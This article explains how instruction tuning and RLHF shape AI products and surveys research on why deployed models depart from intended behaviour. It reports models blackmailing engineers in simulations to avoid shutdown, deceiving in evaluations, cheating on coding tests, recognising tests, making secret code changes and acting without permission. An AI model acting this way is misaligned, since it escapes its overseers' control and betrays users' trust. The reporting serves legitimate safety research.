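# Limits of RLHF and instruction tuning in deployed AI products

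## How instruction tuning and RLHF turn a model into a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. In instruction tuning, a simpler method that usually comes before RLHF, the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. Both are part of post-training, which is all the training a developer gives a model between pretraining (the long first pass over text, mostly from the web) and release. Post-training shapes how chatbots, coding assistants and most other products built on large language models respond to users.

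Developers use post-training to try to set how a product will talk and what it will refuse. Some products have still behaved in public use in ways that their developers had ruled out in writing. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about exactly what each stage of training rewards.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on federal funds, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen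 Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Instruction tuning is the first step. The developer gathers requests paired with good answers, lays them out as conversations, and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Special markers separate the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the user's messages), the user's message, and the model's reply, and the model learns to write the reply when its turn comes. In an example from the web edition of Lambert's RLHF Book, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with more questions about capitals. An instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris.

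Teaching a model by imitation has two limits. A person or another model has to write every good answer, and the training makes those particular words more likely without showing the model what to avoid. Comparisons get around both problems. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Each comparison also includes a worse answer, which shows the model what to avoid.

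### Comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning

In the comparison stage, the instruction-tuned model generates two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all. The rater has to choose even when every answer is wrong, so the data shows which answer the rater preferred but not whether it was correct.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new answer the model writes, far more than raters could supply. The developer therefore trains a reward model on the comparisons to score answers in a person's place. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in a form equivalent to this one:

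$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a single number for answer $y$ to request $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal. The formula predicts that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is one point, and about 88% when it is two. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

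Training the reward model on raters' choices loses information. If raters split 73 to 27 over a pair of answers, the reward model records a gap of one point, whether the minority were careless or wanted something different from the majority. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the predicted split, so a high score means only that an answer is better than the alternatives for that request, not that it is good.

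Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake, the model would drift towards whatever text scores highest, including strange text on which the scores are unreliable because no rater ever saw anything like it. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians), a cost that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The full objective is:

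$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to request $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting version, normally the instruction-tuned model. $D$ is the set of training requests, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests drawn from $D$ and answers drawn from $\pi$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between the two versions: it is the average, over the new model's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it is zero when they agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which earlier researchers had derived:

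$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to $x$ add up to one. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/$\beta$).

To see the effect of that exponential, suppose the starting model has two possible answers to a question, a plain one that it gives 90% of the time and a heavily hedged one that it gives 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the hedged answer one point higher. The hedged answer rises to about 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 94% with $\beta = 0.2$, although a one-point gap corresponds to only 73% of raters preferring it. Under a weak penalty, the trained model therefore almost always gives the majority's choice instead of reproducing the spread of its raters' opinions. If the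 one-point gap was an error in the reward model, the trained model almost always makes that error. Because the exponential multiplies the starting model's probabilities, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however well it would have scored.

No one computes this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it by trial and adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the new and old models' probabilities, then trained on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Many people also use "RLHF" loosely for this method and its relatives.

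### InstructGPT, the 2022 recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pipeline in this form. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote example answers for an instruction-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers each. The team then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website.

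The contractors preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. In January 2022 OpenAI made these models the default on its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, and announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

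The headline result needs care because the people who judged the models were mostly the people whose rankings had been used to train them. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this with a fresh set of contractors, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That rules out a model fitted to the quirks of a few dozen individuals, but it leaves open whether a product should do what raters prefer. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with roughly the same accuracy (72% for raters whose data they were trained on, 70% for others). To save money, the developers had most comparisons rated by only one person, so they could not see where raters would have disagreed.

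Ouyang and colleagues reported several failures in InstructGPT. It accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It hedged on easy questions and declined to predict what would happen if a cannonball were fired at a pumpkin. It also struggled with requests that contained several constraints. The researchers tentatively attributed the hedging to their own instructions, which had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. On this account, the reward model learned to favor the hedged answers that contractors preferred, and InstructGPT learned to hedge even when the answer was clear. This fault was mild, but later, more serious ones developed in the same way, as a reasonable instruction shaped the reward model's scores and training on those scores exaggerated the intended behavior.

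The model usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. This behavior followed from the choice to have contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluation, the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

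### What "RLHF" covers in 2026

InstructGPT is long outdated, and its recipe now describes only one part of post-training. Lambert's textbook divides post-training into instruction tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Tülu 3, from late 2024, is one of the few cases where every stage is public. It was trained on about a million instruction examples, mostly written by other models, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, relied far more on automatic checks and added preference reward models at the end to polish the result. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude run many rounds of such stages and do not publish the details.

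Comparisons also no longer come only from human raters. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a 2026 course on post-training, feedback from AI models has become the default after some early doubts. Price is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from the field that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is clean but biased. Bias is worse for a process that amplifies small reward gaps, because noise tends to average out over many comparisons and a shared bias does not. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset, and nobody outside them knows the proportions of human and AI data used for the latest models.

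For mathematics and code a program can often replace the rater altogether, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on it. That settles whether an answer is correct. It does not settle how much correctness should count against length or style, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. For open-ended work such as reports or advice, developers have turned to rubrics, written lists of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that search for sources and write research reports, shows how a rubric becomes a number:

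$$R_{\mathrm{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

The judge gives report $y$ a score $s_r(y)$ for each criterion $r$, and the reward is the average of these scores, weighted by each criterion's weight $w_r$. Smaller rewards are added for correct format, citation quality and searching enough. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model trained on comparisons, whose reasons can be opaque, and it can be used for tasks that no program can check. However, the reward depends heavily on the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a growing number of methods that mix the two kinds of signal for this reason, and cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers do something similar.

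The remaining ingredient is user signals, which are data from live use such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers. Some companies use them only to compare versions of a model, while others use them to train it. OpenAI has done both. Its fullest public account of how it combines these ingredients is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed a faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on signals from many sources. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written specification, and whether users like them. The faulty update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

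All this changes $r$ in the equations. The reward becomes a weighted sum of scores from several graders, which can be people, reward models or automatic checks. If the developer keeps the KL penalty, the solution has the same form as before, and the weights matter as much as $\beta$ because they are also inside the exponential. Diagnosing a behaviour in a 2026 product therefore means finding which grader rewarded it and how heavily that grader was weighted, since "RLHF caused this" no longer explains much.

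### From trained model to product

Users rarely interact with the trained model alone. A company that builds on it usually writes a system prompt, which may give the date, set a persona or restrict the subject matter. Model providers can place their own instructions above the company's, and users may see neither. Changing the system prompt is also the quickest way to fix a model's behavior. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear), OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It then restored the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

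Filters and monitoring form another layer. When it released InstructGPT, OpenAI said that it would review customers' applications before they went live, run content filters to detect unsafe outputs, and monitor for misuse. It reasoned that safety depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on how the model behaves. For the same reason, test results for a model are weak evidence about a product built on it, and vice versa. A model that refuses a request when tested alone may comply under a product's system prompt, and a product may have a clean record because a filter catches the model's unsafe outputs.

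### What counts as intended behaviour

Judging whether a product has gone wrong requires a statement of what it should have done. Since 2024 OpenAI has published a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the character and values it aims for and the reasoning behind them. An expanded version accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, values such documents because they let outsiders compare what a model does with what its designers intended. Training data and instructions to raters cannot serve that purpose, since they are only means of producing the intended behaviour and the outcome often differs from them. For example, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour that the GPT-4o update produced.

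A specification is weaker evidence of a company's effort. Lambert observes that one company may work hard to make its models follow a mediocre document, while another does very little to make its models follow an excellent one. Specifications also play a part in training (Anthropic trains on its constitution directly), so they help shape the product as well as provide a standard for judging it.

Intended behaviour here means whatever the product should do according to the developer or the deployer (the company that offers the model to users, often a customer of the developer). It need not be good for anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues raised this problem in 2022 when they asked whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The preferences came partly from the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and partly from the researchers, who wrote the contractors'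 instructions and ruled on hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model through the prompts they sent, but customers and their users can want different things. They gave the example of a customer that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The contractors could not have allowed for this, because they never saw the setting in which an answer would appear.

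A developer can be divided in the same way. Lambert describes character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, as a series of small adjustments that labs make over time to improve the user's experience. The adjustments barely affect scores on standard benchmarks, and outsiders do not know how much companies use them to raise engagement. The same methods can instil any trait, good or bad. So when a companion app keeps someone talking until three in the morning, this may be a failure for the user but not for the deployer, and the developer's specification may support either view.

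### Two meanings of "after fine-tuning"

Instruction tuning and RLHF are both forms of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. Businesses also fine-tune models after a developer releases them, so "after fine-tuning" can refer to either the developer's work or a customer's, and claims about the two often get mixed up. For example, a complaint that fine-tuning made a chatbot flattering is about the developer's training, while a finding that safeguards vanish after fine-tuning is usually about training done by customers. The clearest terms are "post-training" for what the developer does before release and "customer fine-tuning" for what a business or an individual does afterwards.

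Ouyang and colleagues noted in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve performance on their own use case. A recent example is Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had released. According to Lambert, during training an AI judge checks the model's attempts at coding tasks against a list of common bugs. When the judge finds one, it inserts a hint into the text, and the model learns to produce without the hint what it would have written with it.

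When a customer fine-tunes a released model, the customer's data or grader replaces $r$ in the RLHF objective, and the released model replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. There is often no KL penalty, because plain supervised training on examples does not include one. The new objective does not include the developer's specification unless the customer adds it. Behaviors from the earlier post-training therefore survive only incidentally, and how much they survive has to be tested experimentally.

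### Four explanations of failure

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why products depart from intended behaviour. Some see the failures as ordinary engineering faults, such as a badly weighted reward or a missing test, that better training and testing will fix. Others are more pessimistic because people approve of some answers that are false or bad for them, so a model trained on approval will learn to give such answers however good the engineering is. A third group holds that post-training changes the pretrained model only superficially, and that further training or an unusual prompt can undo those changes. The last group argues that models learn to satisfy whatever grades them, so they do what the developer intended only as long as the grader rewards it.

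## The view that failures are faults which better training and testing repair

The most optimistic of the four explanations is that failures come from badly weighted rewards, missing tests or vague standards for graders, all of which developers can correct. Its supporters can point to failures that developers have traced and fixed. In its account of the GPT-4o update, for instance, OpenAI blamed a change in the reward mix and the lack of a sycophancy test in its release process, and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when trial users liked the model.

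Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes the broader case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike recalls being nervous in early 2025, when companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and the first heavily trained models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Most such models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried internal memo but says it "didn't age well", because by January 2026 newer models behaved better even though companies had kept scaling up.

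The main evidence for that improvement is automated auditing. One AI model, the auditor, gets a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved much better than the Claude 4 models of that May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike stresses that simple remedies reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to roughly zero: some supervised examples, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model.

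Leike calls auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. A model may recognise a test and behave well only for that reason. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, whereas it would have been expected to misbehave more if the good scores came mainly from recognising tests. Leike does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

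Other researchers see the same trend. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, more capable models also follow their specifications better, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned". David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The optimism is mostly about present products. Leike describes alignment today as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that alignment was not sufficiently solved.

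### Training on written principles

Much of the repair work has gone into replacing vague standards with written ones. In 2022, Anthropic had an assistant that had learned to be evasive, because raters had been asked to choose the more harmless of two answers and a refusal to discuss a subject is perfectly harmless. After one objectionable question, the assistant could keep evading questions for the rest of the conversation. The standard was also hard to inspect because it existed only as tens of thousands of individual choices.

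*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with 16 written principles. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it accordingly. The new version advised against the hacking. They repeated this up to four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

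The reinforcement learning stage followed the RLHF recipe with a different source of comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chose between them according to one of the principles. The feedback model's probabilities became the labels, so a 70% preference for one answer went into the data as 70%. The researchers added human comparisons for helpfulness before training the reward model.

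Raters found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison was not quite fair, because Bai and colleagues told these raters to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, and the human labels were collected before that instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer standard rather than from AI feedback. This hardly matters to the argument that better training repairs failures, since its supporters recommend clearer standards.

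Models trained for too long with the new method became harsh, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that a feedback model that reasoned step by step gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and that training on these made the assistant's answers more extreme. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. The Bradley–Terry formula may explain why, since a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4 points and a 99% preference to about 4.6, and reinforcement learning magnifies gaps exponentially.

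In Constitutional AI the principles produce the labels, but the assistant never learns their text. It has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the policy filters out poor ones.
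3. It deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall and apply rules that are no longer in front of it.
4. It runs reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a coded message asking how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the message, works through the policy on illicit behaviour in its chain of thought, and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) better than GPT-4o and two rival models from 2024. It also refused fewer harmless requests, although developers usually have to trade one of these improvements against the other.

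Yet o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained this way, are on Leike's list of models that deceived. The benchmarks OpenAI highlighted tested jailbreaks and refusals, and the deception appeared outside those areas. Teaching a model a written rule well can fix the behaviour the rule covers without fixing related behaviour.

Character training applies similar methods to personality and values. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3. In a description quoted by Lambert, Amanda Askell, who worked on it there, explains that researchers write descriptions of traits, and the model invents user messages to which a trait is relevant. The model then writes several answers and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. The data contains no human comparisons, although researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open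 Character Training*. They gave three open-weight models 11 personas and found that training shaped character more effectively than a system prompt did. One persona was malevolent, and Leike expects an evil version of Claude would be easy to make too.

Anthropic now also trains models on documents about the character it wants them to have, before training them on conversations that show it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

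### How Anthropic repaired the blackmail fault

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a repair. In simulated workplaces, Claude 4 models acting as agents (carrying out tasks with software tools) sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered and rejected the explanation that some reward had encouraged this, partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in their baseline model. They preferred to explain it by a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which was chats without tools. They suggest that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AIs behave badly. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in one scenario was given a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

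The obvious remedy, training on transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong in scenarios like the ones in the test, worked surprisingly badly. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, and so did a small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

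| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant also gives reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last two rows have the same score, but the advice data probably repaired the model better. Training on test-like scenarios lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. The model trained on advice did better on those audits too, although its data looked much less like the test. Data quality mattered a great deal, since the rate rose from 1% to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

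This finding weakens one item in Leike's evidence. Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to score near zero on blackmail, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score therefore overstated how fully the fault had been repaired. Opus 4.5 is better evidence that a repair can work in situations unlike those used in training.

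Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, and the benefit survived subsequent reinforcement learning. However, they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which should reinforce good behaviour anyway. Long training on tasks that reward results and can encourage cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers do not believe their methods would prevent reward hacking there.

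### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

If developers had to repair every fault separately, they would always be behind. The best evidence that they may not have to comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others.

The OpenAI team chose fifteen traits, among them truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction, and care about what could go wrong. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer, that put a trait under pressure in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a user asking about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good answer includes a clear retraction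 and no invented references.

Two models started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's standard mix, while the other model trained on that mix with 5% replaced by conversations about traits. As expected, the trait-trained model scored higher on new conversations of the same kind, at 0.607 against 0.406 for the baseline. The important results came from 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

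Two further experiments tested whether the effect extends to subjects missing from the trait data. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the second, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still improved on health evaluations. Both results suggest that the model was not just memorising answers for a familiar subject.

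A third experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of the conversations. The researchers kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven of them. The finding strongly supports the repair view, because it shows that changing only the reward, on a small part of the training data, can shift behaviour in many areas.

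The gains came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused or partly refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases that both models had answered. The model also did not lose ability on the science, mathematics and programming tests they ran.

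Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real ChatGPT-style production traffic, which a model should find harder to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model won 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The evaluations differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide for an actual product.

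Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behaviour. They first prefaced health questions with a harmful persona, instructing the model to give misleading medical guidance. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. A helpful persona improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped responding to instructions.

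Next, the researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. Earlier research had found that this kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads far beyond medicine. On a general test of misalignment, the comparison model's score fell by 0.36 and the trait-trained model's by only 0.08. On HealthBench, a medical test, their scores fell by 0.35 and 0.31 respectively, so the trait training did much more to limit the damage outside medicine than within it.

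The fine-tuning result is weaker than it looks because its comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline in the other experiments had received the standard kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore explain some or all of the added resistance, and the researchers say they have not yet separated its effect from that of the trait data. The persona experiment does not have this problem because it used the matched baseline. For the main results, the published error bars reflect variation between sampled answers, not between repeated training runs, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

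### Known and unknown faults

Every successful repair began with a fault that somebody had found, so a record of repairs cannot show how many faults remain, however quick and easy the repairs were. In August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic devised training remedies for ten failures, but researchers had already characterised these failures well. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that the tests were only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody had checked whether the remedies survive extensive further training.

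Fixing blackmail left other faults in place. A year after the original finding, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four other kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, using models from six developers. These included secret changes to code and help with concealing fraud. Recent Claude models, which had received the improved training, sometimes blocked or altered work without permission, though they told the people involved. The researchers deliberately looked for scenarios that would go wrong, so their results are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

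The beneficial-traits study partly answers this objection, because its training improved behaviour on evaluations it had not targeted. If good behaviour depends partly on a few general traits, strengthening them could reduce faults that nobody has yet discovered. But all 53 evaluations measure failures that somebody had already thought of. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores across existing OpenAI models and found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between alignment evaluations. That is more than chance would produce, but a good score on one evaluation is still only weak evidence of a good score on another.

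Supporters of the repair view reply that wide release is how developers find unknown faults. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o update that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal the rest. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a developer that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product with ten million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times daily. Software companies have long relied on wide release to find faults in the same way.

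When faults are found through wide release, users meet them first, and an agent that can act on the outside world may do harm the first time a fault occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes recent incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing, partly to two alignment problems. Repairs can also come too late for the next model. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had already started training GPT-5.5 when it discovered why its models kept mentioning goblins. Wide release also reveals a fault only if somebody recognises it. Users who complain about goblins may still give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them, and the fault will then appear in the developer's data as a success.

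## The view that human approval is the wrong thing to train on

RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, but developers want answers that are true and serve the person asking. Raters usually approve of such answers, which is why RLHF produced useful assistants. When raters prefer a different answer, the model learns to give that one. The second of the four explanations is that many product failures come from this difference between what raters approve of and what developers want, and that training harder on approval makes them worse.

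The argument depends on two gaps. A reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly, so its scores differ from what raters would approve. Raters also make mistakes, so what they approve differs from what is true or good for them. More comparisons narrow the first gap but not the second, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Thumbs-up clicks have the same weakness because they also record approval.

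### Fundamental and tractable problems

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues list many weaknesses of RLHF. They divide them into problems with the human feedback, with the reward model and with the policy, their term for the model in training. They call a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

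| Part | Fundamental | Tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge hard tasks badly; people can be misled; good data costs more; richer feedback takes more effort | Unrepresentative raters; biased raters; malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; a skewed choice of examples |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward cannot represent a diverse society; reward models can generalise wrongly even from correct labels; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive |
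| Policy | It can fail in deployment even after training on correct rewards; optimal agents tend to seek power | Reinforcement learning is hard to do well; attackers can exploit the policy; pretraining leaves biases; outputs become less varied |

Training the reward model and the policy together creates two further tractable problems. As the policy changes, its answers drift away from those the reward model learned from, and developers have to decide how often to collect new comparisons.

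Ten of the 23 problems are fundamental by this test, including four of the five with the reward model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are borderline. They class raters' biases as tractable because developers can select and train raters better, but they class people's susceptibility to being misled as fundamental because no selection process removes human fallibility and training constantly pushes the policy to exploit it.

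A developer can accept the whole list and still be optimistic, since calling a problem "fundamental" means only that RLHF alone won't solve it. Large developers have added AI feedback, automatic checks and rubrics since 2023. Supporters of the repair view see these additions as repairs, while critics of training on approval see them as a concession. Their underlying disagreement is about how much damage approval still does when it is one ingredient among several, and whether the replacements are any better.

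### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The solution to the RLHF objective shows how little bias it takes to cause trouble. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 55% of the time, and the starting model flatters 20% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$:

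$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{new}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of flattery rise about 7.4-fold, and the trained model flatters about 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, they rise about 55-fold, and it flatters about 93% of the time. Nearly half of the raters' choices favoured candour.

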